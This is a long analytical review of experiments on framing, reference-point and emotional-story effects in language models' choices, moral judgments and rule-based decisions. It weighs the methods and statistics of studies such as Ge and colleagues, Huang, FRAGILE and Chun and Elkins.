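The main evidence that reasoning models choose by expected value comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which tested 20 models on three pairs of options. Seven were commercial models or widely used services such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, seven were smaller open models, and six were intermediate training versions of open models. The study varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether models were asked for an explanation. It also presented the options either as stated probabilities or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Each model answered 324 prompts, ten times each.

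The leading models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose much like one another and much like an imaginary agent that always maximizes expected value. Their correlations with that agent ranged from 0.86 to 1. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5. The order of the options strongly influenced their choices but hardly affected those of the reasoning models.

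To find out what separates the groups, Ge and colleagues compared open models that come in both kinds. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has a general chat version and a version trained for mathematics. In all three such pairs, the version trained to reason was more predictable and chose much more like the expected-value agent. The researchers fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices between stated probabilities and found these correlations between predicted and actual choices:

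| Open model | Chat version | Reasoning or mathematics version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Ge and colleagues concluded that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference. That is plausible, but comparing the pairs does not isolate its effect. A reasoning version typically writes out its working before it answers, so the benefit could come from the working itself. The history of the Olmo models fits this explanation, because having been trained to reason was apparently not enough. According to the paper's appendix, the first stage of the chat version started from the first stage of the reasoning version, so the chat version had already received that reasoning training, but it still ended up in the conversational group.

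Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models' choices closer to expected value, but asking for a brief mathematical explanation often moved them away again. Neither request made these models choose like reasoning models. Models also seem to rely on stated probabilities when they calculate. When the prompt listed past payoffs instead of probabilities, every leading model's choices moved away from those of the expected-value agent. The shift was moderate for the leading reasoning models but large for conversational models and most of the open reasoning models.

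### Rewordings or reflections?

Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models are insensitive to "gain/loss framing" while conversational models are highly sensitive to it. The appendix lists the three pairs, and the loss version of each puts the word "Lose" in front of the same amounts, so that a certain gain of 3,500 becomes a certain loss of 3,500. No starting sum makes up the difference, so the outcomes change. The pairs therefore test the effect of reflection, which turns gains into losses, rather than the effect of rewording the same outcomes.

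A reflection should change the choice of anyone who maximizes expected value, because turning gains into losses reverses the ranking. It does so in all three pairs:

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff, A and B | Better as gains | Better as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 | A | B |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
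| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B | A |

The paper's formula for what it calls frame consistency fits this reading. The score is 1 minus the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|, where p is the share of runs in which the model picks a particular option, say A. A model that always picks A in the gain version and never in the loss version scores a perfect 1, while a model that always picks A in both scores 0. If the two versions were true rewordings of each other, a consistent model should pick the same option in both, so these scores would be the wrong way round.

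Even for reflections, the score is hard to interpret. Consider the second pair and four imaginary choosers:

| Chooser | As gains | As losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected value | Gamble | Sure amount | 1 |
| Follows prospect theory with the 1992 figures | Sure amount | Gamble | 1 |
| Always cautious | Sure amount | Sure amount | 0 |
| Flips a coin | Either | Either | 1 |

The expected-value maximizer and the follower of prospect theory make opposite choices but both get a perfect score, as does the coin flipper. The cautious chooser gets the worst possible score, 0, although expected utility theory allows its choices, since someone who dislikes risk enough will turn down both gambles. A chooser that prefers whichever option comes first also scores 0 if one applies the formula to each order separately, as the paper's notation implies. The low scores of conversational models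 could therefore reflect caution, a habit of picking the first option or confusion about losses, so they are not evidence of a framing effect. The same problem affects the paper's finding that people were less sensitive to framing than conversational models.

The claim that reasoning models are insensitive to framing therefore goes beyond what this experiment tested. Chandramouli and Gernand nevertheless cite it to explain why they tested no reasoning models. The experiment does support the claim indirectly. Reasoning models choose almost exactly as an expected-value maximizer would, and such a maximizer ignores rewording when one option has the higher expected value, so reasoning models probably ignore it too in those cases. This argument does not cover ties, and none of the three pairs has tied options.

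### A test of reasoning models with true rewordings

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, kept the relevant facts the same and found a less favorable result. The experiment covered six biases, including framing and anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate), with five management scenarios for each. Models answered on a 7- or 11-point scale. Kraishan compared reasoning models with closely related models that answered directly, or with the same model with thinking switched off. The test included GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

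Across the six biases combined, the irrelevant change in the prompt moved the reasoning models' answers slightly more, by about 3% of the length of the scale. The 95% interval runs from 1% less to 7% more, so there may be no difference. Using more reasoning tokens did not reliably make a model's answers steadier. On the framing scenarios, all seven models tested showed a framing effect, but in the opposite direction to people.

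GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 appear in both experiments, so a difference in models does not explain the different results. The tasks are a more likely explanation. Ge and colleagues asked for a choice between payoffs with known probabilities, which can be worked out by arithmetic, while Kraishan's scenarios call for a judgment on a scale, which cannot. However, Kraishan used only five framing scenarios, and the comparison between reasoning and direct answers pools all six biases, so it could hide a benefit of reasoning that is specific to framing. Kraishan also cites earlier work by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, did resist framing better. In addition, some of the models hardly reasoned at all. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 reasoning tokens per answer on average, regardless of how many it was allowed.

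### Do newer and larger models become more like people?

Bini and colleagues gave sixteen classic questions to twelve GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models released between 2022 and 2024. Six questions are about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten are about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Each model answered each question 100 times.

One preference question pairs the problems with starting sums of 1,000 and 2,000. Unlike the reflections above, these problems keep the final amounts equal, so they test whether changing the reference point alters the choice. Bini and colleagues put both problems in a single prompt and instructed the model to treat them separately. They called an answer rational if the model took the sure option both times, and human-like if it took the sure gain but gambled on the loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like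 answer in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B gave the rational one in all 100.

On the six preference questions, newer models gave human-like answers about 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors and rational answers about 23 points less often. Larger models gave rational answers about 33 points less often than smaller ones of the same generation. They also gave more human-like answers, but that increase was not statistically significant. On questions about beliefs, however, newer and larger models were more often correct. Bini and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that training on human ratings of answers may teach models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them get facts about probability right.

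The trend is based on only six questions, which cover ambiguity and delay as well as gains and losses. The comparison by size is also uncertain, because several companies don't publish their models' sizes. GPT-4o, for instance, counts here as a smaller version of GPT-4.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ge and colleagues, whose most capable models were close to ideal calculators. The age of Bini and colleagues' models is part of the explanation, but only because none of the twelve was a reasoning model. Among those twelve, newer models were more human-like on preference questions, so extending the trend would predict still more human-like models in 2025. The conversational models that Ge and colleagues tested loosely fit that trend, since they were somewhat more like people than the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and depart from the trend.

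The two experiments also differ in whether the options have equal expected value. They do in the problems with starting sums, so a model that maximizes expected value has no reason to prefer either option. In each of the three pairs used by Ge and colleagues, one option has a higher expected value. The format also mattered, because Bini and colleagues' template asked for the choice before the explanation, so a model without a separate thinking step had to choose before writing any reasons. Giving the same two problems to a current reasoning model, with its thinking on and with it off, would be a simple way to separate these explanations.

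Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models with instructions. When they added a sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the share of rational answers to the preference questions rose by 4.3 percentage points across all twelve models. A sentence casting the model as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points. These effects are modest, given that the largest models gave mostly human-like answers to at least half of the preference questions.

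More detailed prompts worked no better than the rational-investor sentence alone. On the three questions based on prospect theory, Bini and colleagues added to that sentence a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility and found no detectable improvement. When they replaced the procedure with a summary of prospect theory and a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, rational answers became about 29 points less common than with the sentence alone, and human-like answers about 20 points more common. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Another possibility is that describing how people choose prompts a model to choose that way, despite the warning.

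### Tests from the second half of 2026

Chandramouli and Gernand, Ge and colleagues, and Kraishan all tested models from 2025 or earlier. Evidence on later models is sparse. In an October 2026 experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that gain-loss wording also affects advice, but they did not ask models to choose between a sure thing and a gamble.

*Engineering Simplicity* (September 2026) includes a small test of the reference point in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy in these auctions is to bid what the item is worth to you. The language models underbid by 2.67 on average. They underbid by 3.44 when the prompt gave them a starting sum and presented the results as losses from it. That prompt also told them to think carefully about what they might lose, so the reference point was not the only thing that changed.

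The most informative of the later tests is of Jev, a model built to return quick decisions for other software to use. Jev returns a probability for each option, with the most probable option as its choice, and writes no text. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested version 1.13.0 in September and October 2026 with a classic framing problem and an edited version of it. In both, the sure option and the gamble have the same expected value.

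Jev's choices hardly changed with the wording. On the classic problem, it chose the sure option in all 500 runs when outcomes were worded as gains and in 97% of 500 runs when they were worded as losses. On the edited problem, it chose the sure option in all 1,000 runs.

The probabilities changed much more than Jev's choices did. On the classic problem, loss wording raised the probability of the gamble by about 34 points, from roughly 5% to 40%, but the sure option usually remained slightly more probable, so Jev still chose it. On the edited problem, loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 points, so the direction of the effect depended on the scenario. Counting only Jev's choices gives a framing gap of 3 points on the classic problem, while drawing each choice at random according to the probabilities would give a gap of about 34. The wording would therefore have little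 effect on a program that uses only Jev's top choice, but it could greatly affect one that uses the probabilities, for example to decide which cases a person should review.

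## Does a model's advice change when the facts of a case are reworded?

A model's advice often changes when the facts of a case are reworded. When Zhang and colleagues stated the same probability as a chance of success or as a chance of failure, models changed their recommendation in about a third of cases, though they almost never went from yes to no. Researchers have reported much larger shifts in other experiments, but some of the rewordings in those experiments also changed the facts.

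A model has good reason to change its advice when the facts change. Even when the facts stay the same, the wording can be a clue to how the person feels. A patient who mentions a 40% chance of failure may be more worried than one who mentions a 60% chance of success, and a human adviser might respond to that worry. People can reasonably disagree about whether a model should do the same, so a study's prompts need as much attention as its results.

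### Success rates and failure rates

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has 240 scenarios, split equally among health care, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. GPT-5, one of the models they later tested, drafted the scenarios, and the researchers selected and edited them. In one, a user is considering investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome." The loss version gives "a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive financial outcome." A third, more neutral version states the estimated probability of a positive outcome.

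Each scenario appears with success chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, for a total of 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered every prompt at a temperature of zero. They gave a recommendation (yes, no or uncertain), rated the risk and their own confidence from 1 to 5, and added a short explanation.

The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%), but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 (0.63%). The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording (1,301 comparisons), followed by "yes" to "uncertain" (681). These two make up 92% of all changes, so when the advice changed, loss wording usually made it one step more negative.

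| Model | Recommendation changed | Yes–no reversal | Rise in rated risk under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed their advice about a third of the time. When Ge and colleagues offered models gambles with stated payoffs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of those that chose almost exactly by expected value. Expected value can't be calculated from the startup prompt, because it omits how large a positive outcome would be and whether failure would cost the whole $8,000. A model has to make a judgment, and both "uncertain" and "no" are defensible.

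Wording had the largest effect on rated risk when success was unlikely. Loss wording raised the rating by an average of 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success, 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. It also raised the models' confidence by 0.79 points at 20%, but lowered it slightly at 80%. The experiment doesn't establish why, but a user asking about a plan that is unlikely to succeed would tend to get a firmer warning by stating the chance of failure than by stating the chance of success.

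The shift also shows up in the text of the answers. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the risk conveyed in the responses at 3.24 under gain wording and 3.51 under loss wording.

To compare these changes with ordinary variation between runs, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios as conversational messages and ran each version three times on three models. Recommendations differed 7.1% of the time between runs of the same message and 34.3% of the time between runs with opposite wordings, an increase of about 27 percentage points. The conversational messages produced changes about as often as the original templates did for the same scenarios (34.2% against 36.8%), so the effect doesn't depend on the templates' stiff wording.

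This baseline is easy to exceed, however, because repeated runs mostly agree at a temperature of zero. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often a recommendation changed between the template and the conversational message when the frame stayed the same. That figure would show how much of the 34% comes from rewording in general.

It is also unclear how the models compare. With the conversational messages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation in 32.0% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.1%, which reverses their order in the table.

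Of the rewordings in this section that carry any meaning, these change it least. A 60% chance of a positive outcome is a 40% chance of anything else, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. But each version names only one of the two outcomes, as the 1981 disease problem did, and a user who mentions failure may be hinting at doubts. Those doubts could justify gentler or more cautious advice, but they don't change the startup's risk, which the models rated higher when the prompt mentioned failure.

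### Giving both probabilities in one standard form

The most effective remedy in the experiment was to put every probability into one standard sentence. Whichever wording the user chose, the prompt gave the chance of a positive outcome as 60% and the chance of no positive outcome as 40%. The rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the average difference in rated risk fell from 0.36 points to about zero.

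The fall was inevitable because the software replaces both sentences with the same one before the prompt reaches the models, which makes the gain and loss prompts identical. The remaining 6.7% is about what one would expect from running a single prompt twice. The result therefore doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to framing.

That could still be useful in a product that gives advice. But the researchers filled in the standard sentence from a template, while a working product would have to find the probability in a user's message and correctly identify the outcome it refers to. The standard sentence also always mentions success first, which could bias the advice. Zhang and colleagues measured only whether the recommendations agreed, not whether they were good.

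A second remedy tests the models better because it left the two prompts different. It added an instruction to identify the chances of success and failure and base the recommendation on them, regardless of phrasing. This is similar to Tversky and Kahneman's proposal to avoid framing effects by translating problems into a standard form. The rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 22.8%, so most of the effect remained. The instruction may have helped less because the models again had to answer before explaining.

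### Asking a moral question the other way round

The question can also be reversed while the story before it stays the same. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on realistic moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a first study with 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, and a second study with 490 people. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 models either gave advice or played a research participant.

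The question in a dilemma about an endowment is worded in two ways: whether the reader approves of an action, or whether the reader opposes it. Someone who answers yes to one version would normally answer no to the other. But all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to both, so the action their answers favored depended on the phrasing.

Cheung told 404 Media that the bias was surprising because people don't show it. The paper suggests that companies may introduce it when they fine-tune models to behave well as chatbots. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models also favored inaction over action. That result is not a framing effect, since acting and failing to act are different choices.

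The two questions may not be opposites. A person with no strong view might neither approve nor oppose, and so could say no to both without contradiction. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, offers evidence on this point from 1.35 million runs, using ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations and 20 dilemmas, mostly the same stories.

In an ordinary yes-or-no answer, the decision is tied to the word that expresses it and to that word's place in the list of allowed answers, and Huang's method separates the three. The experiment varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing, and whether "yes" or "no" came first. Other prompts replaced the words with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no.

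With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the same course of action about 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it required answering "yes" than when it required "no." Huang attributes 70 of those points to the word and 21 to its position. When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no," the model showed no clear preference for the negative answer. Neutrality therefore doesn't explain the gap, because a respondent who neither approved nor opposed the action would have kept giving the negative answer under any label. Turning thinking on reduced the gap by about 70 points.

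With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly consistent in the ordinary comparison, with a gap of 8 points. With neutral labels, however, it endorsed a course of action 42 points more often when doing so meant choosing the affirmative answer. The size of this preference depended on how Huang reversed the question. The main experiment changed only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose." When Huang instead used full questions about the opposite action, in the style of Cheung and colleagues, the preference shrank to between 7 and 13 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Two seemingly valid ways of reversing a question can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model.

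Some changes to a prompt indisputably leave its meaning the same. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)." They conclude that earlier findings about the moral views of language models do not hold.

Huang instead lets a model state its decision in its own words and has a second model classify the answer. The models committed to a course of action in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. Classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and never assigned the same answer to opposite courses. The decisions also matched the models' numerical ratings of each course fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.87. Free text removes the effect of the answer labels, but the wording of the story can still influence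 the decision.

### Two descriptions of one vote

The largest shift comes from a voting game. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to answer as if they were living people and choose between options A and B. Each model answered each version of the game 20 times, in separate conversations.

In the "instrumental" version, anyone who picks A survives, and anyone who picks B dies if fewer than half of people pick B. In the "cooperative" version, the people who picked B die if more than half pick A, but "everyone will survive" if more than half pick B. The models chose B, which Wang and Zhang count as the pro-social action, in 4.3% of runs with the instrumental version and 68.8% with the cooperative one.

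Both figures count refusals and unclear answers as not choosing B. Without those responses, the shares choosing B are 4.5% and 76.5%. The share rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral models, from 0% to 85% for Llama models, and from 9% to 71% for GPT models. For DeepSeek models it rose only from 25% to 35%, which was not statistically significant.

Wang and Zhang call the versions logically equivalent because the same votes lead to the same survivors. This is almost right, but if exactly half of people pick B, the instrumental version implies that those people live, while the cooperative version has no rule for a tie. Readers of the cooperative version also have to infer that A is safe. Only the instrumental version states that every living human is voting.

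The wording also affects what a voter should expect from others. B is dangerous only when few people choose it. If all voters read that everyone will survive when B wins, more of them may pick B, which would make it safer. If they instead read that A guarantees survival, B looks like a choice few others will make. A model could therefore switch from A to B because its prediction about the other voters changed, without being inconsistent about the outcomes.

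The label "pro-social" is also open to dispute, because everyone survives if everyone picks A, and only those who pick B need a majority for B. A careful reader could choose A in both versions without wishing anyone harm. The phrase "everyone will survive" suggests a group goal that readers of the instrumental version have to work out for themselves. The experiment shows that such a suggestion can have a very large effect, but the 64.5-point gap doesn't measure how models respond to rewording alone.

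An exploratory comparison fits the idea that some models worked through the rules. Between the versions, the share of responses choosing B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% among those with a visible thinking process and from 5.4% to 81.1% among the rest. The comparison pools different models, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

### Retelling the whole case

Hwang and colleagues changed far more of the text. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 cases in which a model chooses between two options. Most concern conflicts between a person's roles, such as duties at work and at home. The rest are US Supreme Court cases, moral dilemmas and decisions about which patient to treat first.

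Language models rewrote the cases in three ways. Value-laden narration retells the scenario so that one value, such as security, stands out. The "temporal slice" rewrites the options to stress their effects over either the coming days and weeks or months and years. Vividness turns a plain description of an option into a scene full of action, but without the hardship or pleading of an emotional appeal.

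The researchers slanted these rewordings against each model's original choice. If a model had picked the first option, the new narration favored the values behind the second. In the time condition, they described the rejected option in short-term wording and the chosen option in long-term wording. The flip rate therefore measures how often slanted wording changes a model's choice, which is likely more often than its choice would change between two ordinary descriptions of the same case.

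The table gives the flip rates for the three main models, with the rates for plain paraphrases in parentheses.

| Rewording | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |
| All three | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |

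The paper's headline figure of 28.6% matches the overall rate for Llama alone. Value-laden narration produced about twice the flip rate of a plain paraphrase, and the time slice added 7 to 18 percentage points. Vividness did not increase the flip rate. GPT-4o-mini showed the same order, with flip rates of 30.5%, 18.8% and 7.3%. All of these models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

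The examples in the appendix raise doubts about whether the rewording preserved the facts, even though the model that checked the rewritten cases gave each example full marks. In one moral dilemma, sacrificing a child would prevent a disaster that might end civilization. The original leaves open whether anything else would work, but the new narration calls the sacrifice the "singular, guaranteed path" to survival. Whether an alternative exists matters a great deal in such a dilemma.

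The time example changes the purpose of the money from the community's "immediate needs" in the original option to its "enduring needs" in the rewritten one. Even the vividness example changes a detail. A judge who learns of a new Supreme Court ruling "must stop immediately" in the original but has already stopped in the vivid version.

The checking model's average scores for preserving facts were high, but they were lowest for value-laden narration, the rewording with the largest effect. It scored 4.44 out of 5, compared with 4.95 for the time slice and 4.92 for vividness. Human raters put the three in a similar order, with value-laden narration again lowest.

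In medical triage, the time slice flipped 79% of Llama's decisions, compared with 42% for paraphrases. It also flipped more than half of Mistral's and Qwen's. Triage depends on urgency, so a phrase like "right now" beside one option may be relevant medical information, and moving toward that option could be the correct response.

### Tracing and correcting the shifts inside a model

Hwang and colleagues also looked for effects of the rewordings on the models' internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes text. They used the logit lens, which shows the words a model would favor if it answered at an intermediate layer. The activations for cases in which the decision flipped differed from the others mainly in the last few layers. Under the time slice, Mistral's activations favored words such as "immediate" and "instantly," while under vividness, Llama's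 favored "tie." Value-laden narration produced no readable pattern.

These words are weaker evidence of the mechanism behind the flips than the paper suggests. Words about urgency were already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations shows that the model processed them, not that they caused the flip. The prompt also listed "tie" as a permitted answer, which is a simpler explanation for that word.

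The proposed remedy, VALIGN, changes the activations directly. It begins with a written instruction to step back from urgency and vividness and rely on core values. It then changes the activation vector h at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model:

h* = h + αŵ

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · v̂ᵢ) v̂ᵢ

The vector ŵ comes from the model's activations when the researchers ask it which values guide its decisions, and α sets how strongly to add ŵ. The four vectors v̂ᵢ are the main directions in which time and vividness rewordings move the activations. The second equation removes the part of h* that lies along those directions, so later layers can't use it.

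VALIGN cut the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. Part of this improvement is possible without access to the activations. A general instruction about values in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) lowered the rates to 20.8% in Llama, 21.0% in Mistral and 22.0% in Qwen, so the full method was only about a percentage point better for Qwen. *FRAGILE*, an abstract about the same benchmark, concludes that such prompts don't reliably suppress framing effects. This conclusion fits the results for Mistral, which hardly improved, and for instructions placed next to the case instead of in the system prompt, which often made framing effects worse.

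Hwang and colleagues also report that telling models to judge objectively raised the flip rate to between 51% and 53%. Two unrelated answers to an evenly balanced two-way question would differ about half the time, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' answers in general. They note in the appendix that such prompts also shift the models' original responses, which supports this reading.

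VALIGN had a mixed effect on accuracy in cases that have a correct answer. On triage, accuracy rose for all three models, but only to between 46% and 54%. On role conflicts with the time slice, Qwen's accuracy rose by 16.5 points and Llama's fell by 14.3. With value-laden narration, Mistral's accuracy on role conflicts fell by 18.8 points to 42.1%, although VALIGN had made the model's decisions under that kind of narration slightly more consistent overall.

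## Do emotional stories change decisions that follow explicit rules?

Emotional stories hardly affect a model's decisions when the prompt states a clear cutoff and the facts fall plainly on one side of it. In the largest test, by Chun and Elkins, eight models approved requests at almost the same rate whether the prompt included a hardship story or a neutral passage. Stories may matter more when a rule calls for judgment, but few experiments have tested that.

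### One mortgage application in three versions

In the mortgage case described earlier, the model plays a loan underwriter, and the applicant's credit score of 672 is below the required 680. The applicant meets the other two numerical rules, a debt-to-income ratio of at most 40% and a stated income within 5% of the income on the tax documents. A fourth rule bars the model from considering stories of hardship.

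Of the three versions, one adds an emotional story, one adds a neutral passage, and one raises the score to 700, which requires approval. The stories have three levels of emotional intensity and two styles. One of the most intense describes weeks of severe anxiety and includes a plea for an exception. Its counterpart in the clipped style begins, "Please help. Very bad time. Anxiety bad. Could not function."

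The nine scenarios cover loans, grade appeals and emergency triage, with three on each. In each group, the rules call for approval (or priority treatment) in one scenario and refusal in the other two. For example, one student appeals without documents 48 hours after an exam deadline, and one patient has a blood oxygen level of 89%, below the cutoff of 92%.

The eight models were GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each answered every prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, which produced 16,564 usable answers.

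Replacing the neutral passage with a hardship story changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points. The 95% interval, from −1.7 to +1.4, is within the 3-point margin that Chun and Elkins chose. Few individual decisions changed in either direction. Of 6,734 matched pairs, 194 (2.9%) had different decisions, with 88 changing to approval and 106 to refusal.

More intense stories did not have a larger effect. In a companion run with six models at a temperature of zero, the shift was −0.5 points for the mildest stories, −1.9 for moderate ones and −0.1 for the most intense.

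In the positive control, where the facts required a different decision, the models changed their decision 82.2% of the time. Weaker models probably account for many of the failures. GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3 agreed with one another on 99.7% of decisions on average, while Llama-3-8B agreed with the other open models on only 71% to 73%.

### Removing the instructions and the rules

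In the standard prompt, Chun and Elkins labeled the story inadmissible and told the model to ignore it. In one variation, they called it an "applicant statement" and gave no instruction about it. In others, they deleted the rules against using such stories, moved the story into the list of facts, or did both. They also tried unfamiliar cutoffs, such as a blood glucose level of 187, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.

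| Variation | Shift in approvals (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| Rules against using the story removed | −0.3 | −3.8 to +3.1 |
| Story placed among the facts | +1.1 | −2.5 to +4.8 |
| Rules removed and story among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Answers in free text | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.8 |
| Unfamiliar cutoffs | +0.2 | −7.3 to +7.7 |
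| Reasoning models | −1.4 | −9.3 to +6.5 |

None of these variations produced a detectable shift. But every interval in the table extends past the 3-point margin, so we can't conclude that the effect is negligible in any of them. Chun and Elkins state in an appendix that eight of ten experiments have intervals entirely inside the margin, but only three of the twelve in their own summary do: the main experiment, the run at a temperature of zero and a test in which the prompt orders the model to approve everything. A fourth would barely qualify with the 90% intervals used in equivalence tests.

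On the other hand, the intervals are wider than they need to be. They appear to pool the answers to all scenarios, so the difference between cases that should pass and cases that should fail counts as noise. With the unfamiliar cutoffs, for example, the models made the correct decision in all 480 answers, with and without the story, yet the interval runs from −7.3 to +7.7. The reasoning models' approval rates were also the same with and without the story in every scenario. Their overall shift of −1.4 arose because unusable answers changed the mix of cases.

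Comparing matched pairs avoids this problem. In the main experiment, 88 decisions changed to approval and 106 to refusal, a net shift of −0.3 points with an interval from about −0.7 to +0.1. This calculation is rough because it treats the pairs as independent, although they come from repeated answers to the same nine scenarios. Even so, for these scenarios the main result is stronger than the published interval suggests.

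Missing answers are a smaller concern. Out of 1,080 answers in each condition, Mistral-7B gave 71 unusable ones with the emotional stories and 134 with the neutral passages, so Chun and Elkins call its result only suggestive.

### Easy decisions leave little room for a shift

A model that can tell that 672 is below 680 has an overwhelming reason to refuse. A story could make approval somewhat more probable without changing the answer, as rewording did with Jev. Chun and Elkins reply that most real institutional decisions are also clear-cut. That is a good reason to test such decisions, but it doesn't show that a story has no effect on the model's processing. The probabilities the model assigns to each answer would be more informative than the answers alone.

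In the run at a temperature of zero, 6.3% of matched pairs had different decisions, although almost no sampling noise remained. Chun and Elkins attribute the higher rate partly to the different set of models. The differences within pairs suggest that swapping the passages changed some decisions, but any change of text might have done the same. Comparing two neutral passages would show whether emotion played a role.

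### A pilot with an unexplained flip rate

Chun and Elkins had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 27 stronger stories to check whether their original ones were too mild. Some used extreme emotion, some hinted at relevant evidence and some applied pressure from authority or other people. The approval rate rose by only 0.6 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +4.8. But the flip rates for the three types of story were 48.2%, 42.6% and 42.3%, compared with 2.9% in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference in its main text or appendix.

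An error in pairing the answers could explain the reported rates. If about 34% of answers are approvals and the analysis pairs answers at random across scenarios, about 45% of pairs would differ (2 × 0.34 × 0.66) even if no story changed a decision. That is close to the reported rates, though the match could be a coincidence.

The small average shift doesn't rule out a real effect, because opposite effects could have cancelled out. The stories apparently favored the wrong decision in each scenario, which would mean approval in six scenarios and refusal in three. If they led the models to approve a third of the cases that should fail and refuse two-thirds of those that should pass, 44% of decisions would change but the approval rate would stay the same. Results for each scenario would show whether this happened. Without them, the pilot is weak evidence that strong stories have no effect.

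### Where stories did change decisions

Chun and Elkins later added five immigration scenarios, with rules about income, wages, filing deadlines and time spent in the country. Across the same eight model families, emotional stories raised approvals by 0.8 points (interval +0.4 to +1.1), an effect that is detectable but well inside the margin.

The average is misleading because nearly all of the increase came from Llama-3-8B, which approved 6.1 points more often with an emotional story (interval +3.2 to +8.7). Six other models showed no shift, and Mistral-7B shifted by −0.2 points. Llama-3-8B also passed only 45.4% of the positive controls in these scenarios, so it was bad at applying the rules in general. An average over eight models could hide a serious problem in the one a lender or agency uses.

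The scenario with the most extreme stories, about torture and persecution, produced no shift in any model. The models had to decide whether an asylum applicant had filed within 365 days. Under US law, some late applicants can qualify by showing extraordinary circumstances, so a real officer might have to consider such a story. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that emotional accounts can imply a claim to an exception. A model that applies only the deadline could therefore decide a real case wrongly, even though it would be consistent.

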